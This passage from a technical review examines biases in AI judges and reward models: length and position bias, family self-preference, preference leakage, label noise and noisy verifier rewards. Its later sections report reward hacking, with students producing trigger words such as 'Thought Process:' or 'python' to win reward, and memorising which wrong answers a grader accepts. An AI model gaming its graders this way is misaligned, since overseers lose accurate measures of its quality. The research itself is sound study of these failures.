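A correlation of zero means that length and verdict are unrelated, whereas zero excess in the multilingual study means that the judge chooses the longer response as often as people do. A judge that agreed perfectly with the study's annotators would choose the longer response 60.2% of the time and show no excess, but its correlation would be about 0.2 if every pair had the same gap in length. A correlation near zero is therefore evidence of an unbiased judge only if people's verdicts on the same pairs are also unrelated to length.

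A correlation also gives more weight to pairs with a large gap in length. A judge that usually chose the longer response but rejected a few very long ones could have a correlation near zero. This probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because the multilingual study found the most bias where the gap was large. For overall quality, judges favoured the longer response 0.2 points less than people did when the lengths differed by under 25%, and 9.1 points more when one response was at least twice as long.

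The choice of judges and the languages don't explain the difference between the two studies either. Four judges appear in both. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, had one of the lowest correlations on MT-Bench, at 0.0011, yet it exceeded the human preference for length by 9.9 points in the multilingual test, the second-largest excess among the twelve judges. The average excess in English alone was 7.5 points. The remaining possible explanations are the responses, the prompts and the measures. Norman and colleagues used one prompt template and warn against reading their result as proof that length bias has gone.

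Length seems to affect the judge's choice most when the responses are otherwise similar. In the multilingual study, when the annotators called a tie but the judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. Preference pairs sampled from a single model contain many near-ties, so even a modest length bias could decide a substantial share of their labels.

Neither study changed length while holding content fixed. Soumik (2026), in a second paper titled *Judging the Judges*, came closer by using two kinds of pairs. In expansion pairs the longer response contains added filler, and in truncation pairs the longer response is the complete one. All the judges chose the complete response in 88–100% of truncation pairs. On expansion pairs, three judges, including a Llama model, favoured the filler, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44, and GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04.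 Claude leaned towards the shorter response at −0.12, so a correction that assumes every judge prefers longer responses would make its bias worse.

### A judge's own family

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own responses more than their quality deserves. Family preference is the same tendency towards responses from related models. A simple test of whether a judge picks its own family's responses more often than others confuses bias with quality, because if Qwen models write the best responses, a fair Qwen judge should pick them most often.

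Awuni and colleagues measured the size of this confusion in their panel of four model families. They write the average support that judge j gives to responses from family c as

P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

where b_c is the general strength of that family's responses and γ_jc is the extra support from this particular judge. For a family f, the plain test compares the judge's support for f with its support for the other three families. This works out to (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff), so the family's strength is still in the result. The corrected test keeps the responses fixed and changes the judge. It compares the support f receives from its own judge with the average support it receives from the other three judges. The strength term cancels, leaving (4/3)γ_ff.

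Model judges also favor responses from their own model family, by an estimated 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma across the four families. These estimates are corrected for quality by comparing a judge's support for its own family with the other judges' support for that family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen responses 62.0% support and the other families 46.0% on average, a gap of 16 points. The other judges also rated Qwen highly, at 54.4%, so the corrected estimate is 7.6 points. The Yi judge gave its own family 49.7% and the others 50.1%, which shows no bias before correction. The other judges gave Yi only 42.1%, so its corrected estimate is also 7.6 points.

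The other three judges might all undervalue some real strength, so Awuni and colleagues also added human verdicts to a statistical model of the results, and the family effect barely changed. This check is useful but weak, because the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

Judges may favor responses from their own model family partly because the text is familiar. On average, a judge assigned about twice as much probability to each token of a response from its own family as to each token of other responses. With other factors held constant, a response's odds of winning were 35% higher if it came from the judge's family. After also controlling for how predictable the text was to the judge, the odds were only 12% higher, a 61% drop in the underlying coefficient. This does not prove that predictability causes the preference, because shared training could make a text both easier to predict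 and more like what the judge favors, and clear writing is often predictable too.

Judging each pair in both orders can hide family preference. Awuni and colleagues scored a pair as a tie if the verdict reversed when the order was swapped, which removes any family preference the judge had on that pair. Among pairs whose verdict survived the swap, the overall estimate of family preference was 21.1 points, compared with 6.7 for all pairs. The higher figure is not a better estimate, because it comes from a selected group of pairs in which the more stable judges count for more.

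Mikhailov and colleagues corrected for quality differently, by measuring how much more a judge favoured a related model than people did, then subtracting the same excess for six unrelated judges. Nine of twelve pairs of judge and related model showed a preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points. Judges did not always favour related models. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own. The preference for related models was largest for overall quality and naturalness, and smallest for safety.

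### Preferences passed on through training

A judge can also favour a student model because the student learned from a teacher related to the judge. The teacher and judge may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or both may belong to one family. The student picks up the teacher's wording, format and style, and a judge with similar preferences scores them higher. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this problem.

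In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three teachers then acted as judges, comparing the students on two public question sets.

The leakage score takes two students and their two teachers. For each student, it measures how far the win rate its own teacher gives it exceeds the average of the win rates both teachers give it, as a percentage of that average. The score is the average of the two students' results. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and that student's result is 20%.

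| Teachers compared | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, so each rates the other's student about as highly as its own. The score measures only how the two judges disagree, so it can't identify which one is at fault. Still, it shows that a student's apparent quality can depend heavily on whether its teacher is also its judge. In further tests, the smallest students had the highest scores. Li and colleagues suggest that small models learn mostly surface features such as format.

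Training on a teacher's responses can also change a student model's preferences as a judge. *LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro et al., 2024) trained models on a teacher's responses to 52,000 ordinary prompts, with no verdicts in the data. After learning from the smaller Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B chose answers from Llama-based models 4.4 points more often, and its agreement with people fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. When Llama 2 7B learned from Mixtral, it moved towards Mixtral's preferences, and its agreement with people rose by 4.6 points. These models are old, but the result means ordinary supervised fine-tuning can pass a bias to a future judge.

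Bias can pass more directly to a small judge when developers train it on a large model's verdicts to save money. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that such a judge learns to overrate its teacher's responses, which they call teacher preference bias. They trained Mistral 7B on verdicts and written feedback from either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, then tested it on two standard sets of human preferences and a special third set. In the third set, GPT-4 always wrote the worse response, under instructions to go off topic, make factual errors or leave the answer incomplete.

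| Source of training verdicts | MT-Bench accuracy | Chatbot Arena accuracy | Accuracy when GPT-4's response is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 46.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.5% | 56.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4 | 70.0% | 58.3% | 18.2% |

The GPT-4-trained judge scores highest on both standard tests but lowest on the special set, so a developer who checked only general accuracy would choose it and miss the bias. Some of the decline on the special set is not specific to the teacher, since the untrained model already scored below chance there and training on GPT-3.5's verdicts also lowered its accuracy. The 8.7-point gap between the two trained judges is better evidence of teacher preference.

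Liu and colleagues kept only the examples on which both teachers had chosen the same winner, to separate the effect of the labels from that of the written feedback. The gap shrank to 5.0 points, and they conclude that both labels and feedback carry the bias. With a second training set, however, the same filter widened the gap from 6.1 to 7.3 points, so the evidence is stronger for the feedback than for the labels. Their remedy uses a less biased assistant model to filter out doubtful labels and rewrite the feedback to focus on serious flaws. It raised accuracy on the special set to 39.1%, which is still below chance.

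### Biases inside reward models

A reward model usually scores one response at a time, so there is no response order to swap, but it can still learn the other biases from its training labels. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four at or near the top of a public ranking and one older model based on DeBERTa.

The test for length bias used school mathematics problems with three responses each: a correct one of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and a padded correct one of about 477. An unbiased model should prefer a correct response to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct response is padded. The older model preferred the padded version. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to prevent length bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored the incorrect response above the padded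 correct one.

Expressing uncertainty also lowered the scores. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models even preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge, so a student model trained on their scores would learn to sound confident when it is wrong.

Fein and colleagues found a different form of position bias. Results shifted by 2 to 28% depending on where the correct answer appeared in a list of options. Reordering the options exposes this bias, but swapping two separately scored responses would not.

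The models also rewarded agreement with the user. On questions that reward models could answer correctly on their own, they favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Scores also varied with writing style. For each of ten language models, the researchers measured how much more probable a response was under that model than under the others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlation averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

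They could reduce some of these biases without retraining. A reward model represents each response internally as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists for padded responses and again for concise ones, and took the difference as a direction p, scaled to length one. They then removed the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

This reduced the biases from length and hedging, and it reduced the position effect in three of the models. When Fein and colleagues removed all three directions together, average accuracy on a general test fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method failed to correct the bias toward agreeing with the user, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses. They also class the preference for particular writing styles as resistant to this simple correction,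 since style is entangled with content.

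## Can position bias be removed from preference labels?

A developer can easily stop position bias from favouring one kind of response. Recovering the labels an unbiased judge would have given is harder, and most corrections require extra calls to the judge or discard usable data.

### Randomising the order

The correction that takes the least compute is to show the two responses in random order and ask the judge once. This matters most when the responses come from different sources. If a script always puts the larger model's response first and the judge favours the first slot, the labels overrate the larger model, and the student learns to imitate its style. Random order keeps position bias from systematically favouring either model, but it doesn't correct any individual label.

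In the earlier log-odds model, suppose the quality gap between two responses is 1 and the judge's bias towards the first slot is 2. When the better response comes first, the log-odds of picking it are 1 + 2 = 3, a probability of 0.95. When it comes second, they are 1 − 2 = −1, a probability of 0.27. If the order is random, the judge picks the better response 61% of the time, compared with 73% for an unbiased judge.

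### Judging both orders and averaging

The next option is to label each pair in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of calls. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) did this with PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, an early comparison of AI and human feedback. They gave the model instructions, a text and two candidate responses, and asked it to explain which was better. They then added the explanation to the prompt, read off the probabilities that the next token would be "1" or "2", and rescaled these to sum to one. After repeating the process with the candidates swapped, they averaged the two results into a soft label, such as 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other, and trained the reward model to match it.

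Smaller labellers were less accurate and more biased. On summaries of Reddit posts, the large version of PaLM 2 agreed with people on 78.0% of pairs, the small version on 73.8% and the extra-small version on 62.7%. They chose the same position in both orders on 18%, 21% and 56% of pairs respectively. In those cases the large version nearly always chose the first response, while the other two nearly always chose the second. Averaging over both orders works whichever position the judge favours, and the developer doesn't need to know which it is. But the agreement figures already include this averaging, so it did not bring the smallest labeller up to the level of the largest.

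In the numerical example, averaging 0.95 and 0.27 gives 0.61. This restores the right winner, as it does for any positive gap, but the label is weaker than the unbiased judge's 0.73. The table shows the same calculation for other gaps, with the bias still at 2.

| Quality gap | Probability when better response is first | Probability when it is second | Average | Unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
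| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities cancels the bias exactly under this model. The log-odds of 3 and −1 average to 1, which is the true gap and corresponds to a probability of 0.73. In practice, the bias may vary from pair to pair, and small changes in probability near 0 or 1 greatly change the log-odds. For example, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 are almost the same, but their log-odds differ by 2.3.

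Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, derived how much averaging the probabilities weakens a judge. They define sensitivity as the amount by which a judge's log-odds change for each unit of quality difference. Let D be the judge's chance of picking the first of two equally good responses, minus its chance of picking the second. For responses of nearly equal quality, averaging multiplies the judge's sensitivity by about

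1 − D²

With a bias of 2, D is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, so the factor is 0.42. This fits the example, where the averaged label of 0.61 has log-odds of 0.45 instead of 1.

They then checked the effect on published verdicts from 18 judges. For the 15 judges where they could make the comparison, they estimated sensitivity from averaged verdicts and again from a model with a separate term for position. The median ratio of the first estimate to the second was 93%, but the ratio was only 71% for gemma-3n-E4B and 54% for Llama-4-Scout. Both sensitivities are estimates, because the true values are unknown. The ratios were typically within about 5% of what the formula predicts.

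This weakening does no harm if the developer stores only the winner. It matters if a reward model trains on the soft labels, or if the developer pools several judges, because the more biased judges' labels then carry less weight. It can also make a useful judge look poor. On verdicts about UltraFeedback responses, Mixtral-8x7B ranked 19th of 20 judges for sensitivity without the position term and 15th with it. On MT-Bench, adding the term moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 to the top of the model ranking, which matched human votes. A developer can make this correction only if the records include both the winner and the order in which the judge saw the responses.

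Unlike comparing two finished verdicts, averaging probabilities can extract information from pairs where the verdicts conflict. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B choose between "better", "equal" and "worse" in both orders. Combining the verdicts from the two orders gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of labelled pairs, with a tie counted as half right. Combining the probabilities before taking a verdict gave 73.1%. The two methods can differ only when the orders disagree, so the whole gain came from those pairs.

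Averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders works only if those probabilities reflect some doubt. If the judge is 99.9% sure of the first slot in both orders, the average is 0.5 and doesn't show which response is better. Written reasoning tends to remove doubt. When GPT-4o compared pairs from RewardBench, the average spread of its verdict probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. GPT-4o was also more accurate without reasoning, at 90.5% against 88.6%. Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate without it, at 68.6% against 74.2%, so a developer with a small judge may have to choose between more accurate verdicts and more informative probabilities.

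### Keeping only stable verdicts

A stricter approach is to judge both orders and discard every pair on which the verdict changes. In the example, if the two verdicts are independent, the judge picks the better response in both orders about 0.95 × 0.27 = 26% of the time and the worse one about 0.05 × 0.73 = 4% of the time. The developer discards about 71% of such pairs, and about 88% of the remaining labels are right.

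An unbiased judge with the same gap of 1 would lose only 39% of the pairs, but its remaining labels would also be 88% right. The bias does not affect the accuracy of the remaining labels because it raises the log-odds in one order and lowers them by the same amount in the other. Under this model, discarding pairs removes all the damage to accuracy but leaves the developer with less data.

However, discarding pairs with conflicting verdicts removes more hard pairs than easy ones. With the same bias, 73% of pairs with a gap of 3 survive, compared with 29% of pairs with a gap of 1. A dataset that starts with equal numbers of both ends up with 71% easy pairs. The filtered data also keeps any error that does not depend on order, such as a preference for padding. Conflicting verdicts can still contain information, as the RewardBench result shows, so discarding them wastes some of the information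 the developer paid for.

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a version of this filter to prepare data for a judge of creative writing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1,000 pairs with known winners, each in both orders, and gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time. They kept only the 500 pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders. Because they knew the winners, they could also remove verdicts that were stable but wrong, which a developer labelling new data can't do.

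### Allowing a tie

In the study of article summaries described earlier, Zarei and colleagues found that letting a judge answer "equal" often does not reduce position bias, although it should if position decides the verdict when the judge sees little difference. The option reduced outright reversals in seven of eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, but many judges then named a winner in one order and a tie in the other. Total disagreement, counting both kinds, rose in six of the eight.

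A tie option worked better when the judge also had to write an analysis of the summaries before comparing them. Zarei and colleagues required this analysis and had judges assess consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency separately. The table shows how often swapping the order of the summaries changed the verdict in any way. The last column shows how often the full procedure produced the same winner in both orders.

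| Judge | Article placed | Forced choice | Tie allowed | Tie and written analysis | Same winner in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 53% | 70% | 18% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | after | 33% | 31% | 13% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | before | 28% | 38% | 36% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | after | 46% | 43% | 36% | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 27% | 39% | 18% | 15% |
| GPT-5-mini | after | 49% | 57% | 28% | 13% |
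| GPT-OSS-120b | before | 25% | 39% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | after | 24% | 31% | 12% | 24% |

Zarei and colleagues report that the combination cuts disagreement by 44–65% compared with judging by separate criteria without a tie option or an analysis. That baseline is less consistent than a plain forced choice in seven of the eight settings. Compared with the plain forced choice, the full procedure still reduces disagreement in seven settings, but it increases disagreement for GPT-4o-mini when the article comes first.

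Much of the new consistency comes from ties. The judges answered "equal" in both orders on 51–67% of comparisons and gave a usable winner on only 9–29%. Standard DPO needs a winner and a loser, so tied pairs are discarded too. Some of these ties are probably correct, since summaries in pairs that tied in both orders were more alike on average than those in pairs with a winner in both orders. But the study had no human verdicts, so it can't show how many real differences the judges missed.

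### Scoring each response alone

Scoring each response separately avoids position bias because the judge sees only one response at a time. It can also take fewer calls than pairwise comparison when there are many responses per prompt. For example, four responses need four calls, whereas comparing every pair in both orders needs twelve. The main drawback is that two responses often get the same score.

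Lee and colleagues avoided most ties by using the judge's probabilities. They asked for a score from 1 to 10 and calculated the average

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

where P(i) is the probability the judge assigns to score i. A response with a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8 gets 7.4, while one with the chances reversed gets 7.6. They used this score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of the starting model 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same labeller compared pairs and a reward model learned from its labels. The two procedures differ in more than the scoring, because the direct one has no separate reward model that can become outdated as the student changes.

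Wang and colleagues measured how much information is lost by keeping only a judge's most probable score. On a nine-point scale, that score tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, the average score still identified the better response about 70% of the time. A 99-point scale did not reliably reduce ties in the most probable score, but it did reduce ties in the average rounded to the nearest point, to 3% of pairs for GPT-4o and 7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

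Weaker judges do better when they score each response separately than when they compare two. On RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B reached 79.3% with separate scoring and at most 76.8% when it saw both responses. GPT-4o reached 88.0% with separate scoring and 90.5% when comparing. A strong judge can apparently use the second response as a reference point, and it loses that advantage with separate scoring.

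### Training the judge to be consistent

The most demanding correction is to retrain the judge. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama judges on 22,000 pairs of responses in which the better one was known. To produce the worse response, they had a model answer a distorted version of the prompt or, for mathematics, took a solution with a wrong final answer. The basic reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. In a second version, the judge saw each pair in both orders and received the reward only if both verdicts were correct. They also trained a judge to score each response separately, rewarding it when the better response got the higher score.

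The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter judge on PPE Correctness, a test with checkable answers in subjects such as mathematics and code. The first column of figures is calculated from the accuracy in each response order. For the judge that scores each response separately, a tie counts as half right.

| Version of the judge | Average accuracy | Right in both orders | Verdict reversed, or scores tied |
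|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.4% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Trained on one random order per pair | 58.0% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Trained on both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Trained with the consistency reward | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Trained to score alone | 58.5% | 53.8% | 9.4% |

Adding the second order to the training data did not change the reversal rate on this test, though it reduced the rate on JudgeBench from 32.9% to 27.7%. The consistency reward reduced the rate on PPE Correctness from 36.8% to 28.7%. But average accuracy did not improve, so some of the newly stable verdicts must be wrong. The share of pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders rose from at most 24% to about 27%. A filter that keeps only stable verdicts would not remove these errors.

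Training a judge to score each response alone produced far fewer undecided pairs, but not a better judge overall. The average accuracies of all four trained versions are within a point of one another. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that scoring alone works better, because that judge was right on 53.8% of pairs and the best comparing judge was right in both orders on only 43.9%. But this test is harder for the comparing judge, which has to be right twice.

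Jia and colleagues tried to balance their writing judge during training. After its initial training on the filtered examples, the judge favoured the second response. They then used reinforcement learning on pairs in both orders, and adjusted the strength of the training signal in each batch. For a correct verdict in favour of the first slot, they multiplied the signal by

(number of verdicts for the second slot) / (half the batch size)

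and did the reverse for a correct verdict in favour of the second slot. If 60 of 100 verdicts favour the first slot, correct verdicts for that slot count 0.8 times as much as usual and correct verdicts for the second slot count 1.2 times as much.

The judge's first-place rate moved to about 50% during reinforcement learning even without the weights. The weights only made it fluctuate less from batch to batch, which Jia and colleagues show in a graph without giving a number. A balanced first-place rate is also weak evidence of consistency, and it did not make the judge accurate. The finished judge was right on 57.5% of pairs in their test of cultural and creative writing.

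Training can also target many biases at once. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test of 12 biases, including position, length and fake authority. They measured how often a judge's correct verdict becomes wrong when they add a misleading feature to the pair. To test position bias, they moved the worse response to the first slot, which misled the untrained Qwen2.5-7B on 30.0% of the pairs it had originally judged correctly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 9.6%.

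For training, they had GPT-4o write additional bad responses that contained subtle errors and prominently displayed a misleading feature. For biases that don't depend on the response, they changed the order or the surrounding prompt. Training with these examples reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate across all 12 biases from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without them reduced it only to 20.7%, so the examples account for most of the improvement. Agreement with the correct labels on JudgeBench was slightly lower with the examples (49.7%) than without them (53.4%), but both figures were well above the untrained model's 37.1%. These results pool all the biases, so they don't show how much position bias improved.

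The trained judge may also have overcorrected. Its accuracy rose from 72.1% on the original pairs to 77.4% after Zhou and colleagues added the misleading features, while the untrained model's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 61.4%. A judge that ignored the features would score about the same on both versions. In most of these tests the worse response has the added feature, so the judge could have learned to treat a citation or a confident tone as a sign of a bad answer. Testing it on pairs where the better response has the citation would show whether training removed the bias or reversed it.

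## What does noise in the labels do to the trained model?

Position bias reaches the student only through the labels, so it helps to convert it into a share of wrong labels first. Suppose a judge follows the slot on 30% of pairs, whatever the responses contain, and errs on 10% of the rest. If the developer shows the responses in random order, the slot-driven verdicts are wrong half the time, and the total share of wrong labels is

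0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.22

The slot accounts for 15 of these 22 percentage points, but in random order its errors give the student no rule to learn.

If a script always puts model A's response first, the same errors systematically favor A. Suppose A and B each write the better response in half the pairs. Then 22% of the labels are still wrong, but A wins 65% of the comparisons instead of 50%. If A wrote the better response in 70% of the pairs, the error rate would fall to 16%, but A would still win 76% of the comparisons instead of 70%.

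### Random flips weaken a preference

Suppose a careful judge would prefer response A with probability p, and each label then flips with probability e. The recorded label names A if the judge chose A and the label stayed, or if the judge chose B and the label flipped. Together these have probability

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e

At a flip rate of e = 0.2, a preference of 0.9 becomes 0.74. The preference stays above one half for any flip rate below 50%, so a reward model with enough data can still rank the two responses correctly. But it learns a smaller gap between their scores because the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05. The preference's distance from one half is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so the number of labels needed to distinguish it from a coin toss grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 at e = 0.2 and 25 at e = 0.4.

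More data doesn't correct systematic errors. If 20% of the labels are wrong because every label on one kind of pair is wrong, the error rate e is 1 for those pairs and 0 for all others. A preference of 0.9 becomes 0.1 for those pairs, and extra labels only make the reward model learn the wrong ranking more reliably.

Experiments with random flips mostly fit this account. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models kept their accuracy until the flip rate reached 30–40%, while their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank sooner, halving at 16% swapped labels for a model based on DeBERTa and at 33% for one based on Gemma 2. A reward model trained on pure noise ordered responses by length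 rather than scoring them randomly.

The smaller gap matters in reinforcement learning. With a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model π_ref, the best possible student is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x,y) / β )

where r is the reward. Halving every difference in reward has the same effect as doubling β, so the student changes less. A developer could compensate with a lower β, but a check of the reward model's accuracy would not reveal the need.

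Label noise does more harm in some tests. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, flipped 10–40% of the labels in one dataset and trained Llama 2 7B on the result. Accuracy at telling good responses from bad fell markedly as the flip rate rose, both with DPO and with a separate reward model.

Training can tolerate more noise when the labels are graded. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Replacing 25% of the labels with random levels did not lower the model's accuracy on RewardBench, and the model still learned something useful at 50%. Fewer labels are reversed than these percentages suggest, because a random level favors the wrong response only three times in seven, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses about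 11%.

They also tested a systematic error by moving labels one level, as an annotator with a skewed sense of the levels might. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without noise. Their reward model learns the boundaries between levels from the data, so the boundaries can move to compensate. A systematic error does little harm when the model has a separate parameter that can account for it.

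### When the reward is only right or wrong

In reinforcement learning, the reward is often a plain 1 or 0 from a judge or from a program that checks the final answer. Let a be the false-positive rate, the chance that a wrong response earns 1, and b the false-negative rate, the chance that a right response earns 0. If errors depend on nothing else, a wrong response earns a on average and a right one earns 1 − b. The benefit of being right is therefore

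J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. This comparison removes the constant a, and the learning signal shrinks to J times its noise-free size. When both error rates equal e, J is 1 − 2e, the same factor as for flipped preferences.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was 0.90. A language model checking the same kind of answers rejected 16.2% of right ones and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was 0.50. In theory, learning slows when J is positive, stalls when J is zero and reverses when J is negative, because wrong responses then earn more reward than right ones. False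 positives do somewhat more damage than the theory predicts. With J at 0.3, a code model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without noise.

The table shows results that Gupta and Joshi collected.

| Task | Error in the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | Flipped on 40% of questions | 72.0% right, against 75.9% without noise |
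| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | Flipped on 30% of questions | Training collapses |
| Code | Flipped for up to 15% of whole groups | Best result within 2 points of the clean run |
| Code | Flipped for 10% of individual responses | Loses 3.0–4.7 points |
| Mathematics | The model's own wrong answers used as the key for 10% of questions | Loses 1.5 points |
| Mathematics | The same for all questions | Loses 9.8 points |
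| Arithmetic | Wrong responses rewarded if they contain "python" | Falls from 85.6% to 0.6% |

The theory does not predict Llama's collapse, since J was still 0.4. It also ignores how errors are distributed within a group. If all eight responses in a group are correct, flipping all their rewards leaves the rewards equal, so the group gives GRPO no training signal. Flipping only one reward gives a correct response a large penalty, because its reward is then 2.6 standard deviations below the group's average. This probably explains why flipping the rewards of individual responses does more harm than flipping whole groups.

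Qwen's tolerance of noise may also be partly an artefact. Rewards assigned at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on one popular mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. When given the first 60% of each problem's text, the model could complete the rest for 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so it had probably seen the test before. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but of the 46 reviewed studies that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family.

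*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar split. The experimenters replaced correct answers in the answer key with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the key corrupted. Llama got worse with 50% corrupted, as did Qwen on graph problems. Llama also fitted the corrupted answers almost as fast as the clean ones, which suggests that it was memorising them.

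The keyword "python" did so much damage because the student could produce it at will. Whether a student learns to exploit such a loophole depends on how often it produces the trigger by chance and how reliably the trigger is rewarded. In the same arithmetic experiments, a reward for opening with "Certainly" held accuracy at 64.3%, but the student did not exploit a trigger that was rewarded only half the time. Model judges have similar loopholes. One judge tended to approve responses that merely opened like reasoning, and after training on its rewards, 94% of the student's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

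A false positive does far less harm if the student cannot trigger it. Weak unit tests that passed some incorrect programs inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate.

### Which errors spread to new questions?

Yue and Vance (2026) tested what a student model carries over from its grader to questions it never trained on in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. In 814 training runs, they taught Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored 0.5, so answering gave a higher average score only when the student was right more than half the time. Each run used 750 training questions and about 750 others for testing. The graders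 included an answer key, five open judges of roughly the students' size, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders whose errors the researchers placed by hand.

Students learned to exploit a judge's errors about single answers on the training questions, but this barely carried over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points. In a more controlled test, the grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, picked by a formula that no model could guess. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the students' wrong answers to training questions, because the students had memorised which wrong answers it accepted. On new questions it accepted 35–36%, about the rate expected by chance.

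A grader's correct knowledge also had little effect beyond the training questions. Yue and Vance estimate that it corrected about one answer in a hundred on new questions. They compared the trained students with a simple rule: sample the untrained student 32 times and abstain where its answers agree least. On a 100-point scale, students trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained with a judge that saw the reference answer scored 1.0 above, both within sampling error.

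When a judge wrongly rejected answers to a whole kind of question, the error did spread to the trained model. Llama correctly answered 12 of the training set's 17 questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, but a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B rejected 11 of those 12 answers. The judge had the relevant knowledge, giving "Rome" a 96% chance of being the right capital for the Roman Republic, but Yue and Vance had set it to accept only answers it scored above 98%. They did so because at its default setting it accepted so many wrong answers that students never learned to abstain.

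After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it could name before, none of which appeared in training. It still named nearly all capitals of present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so training had changed whether Llama answered and left its knowledge mostly intact.

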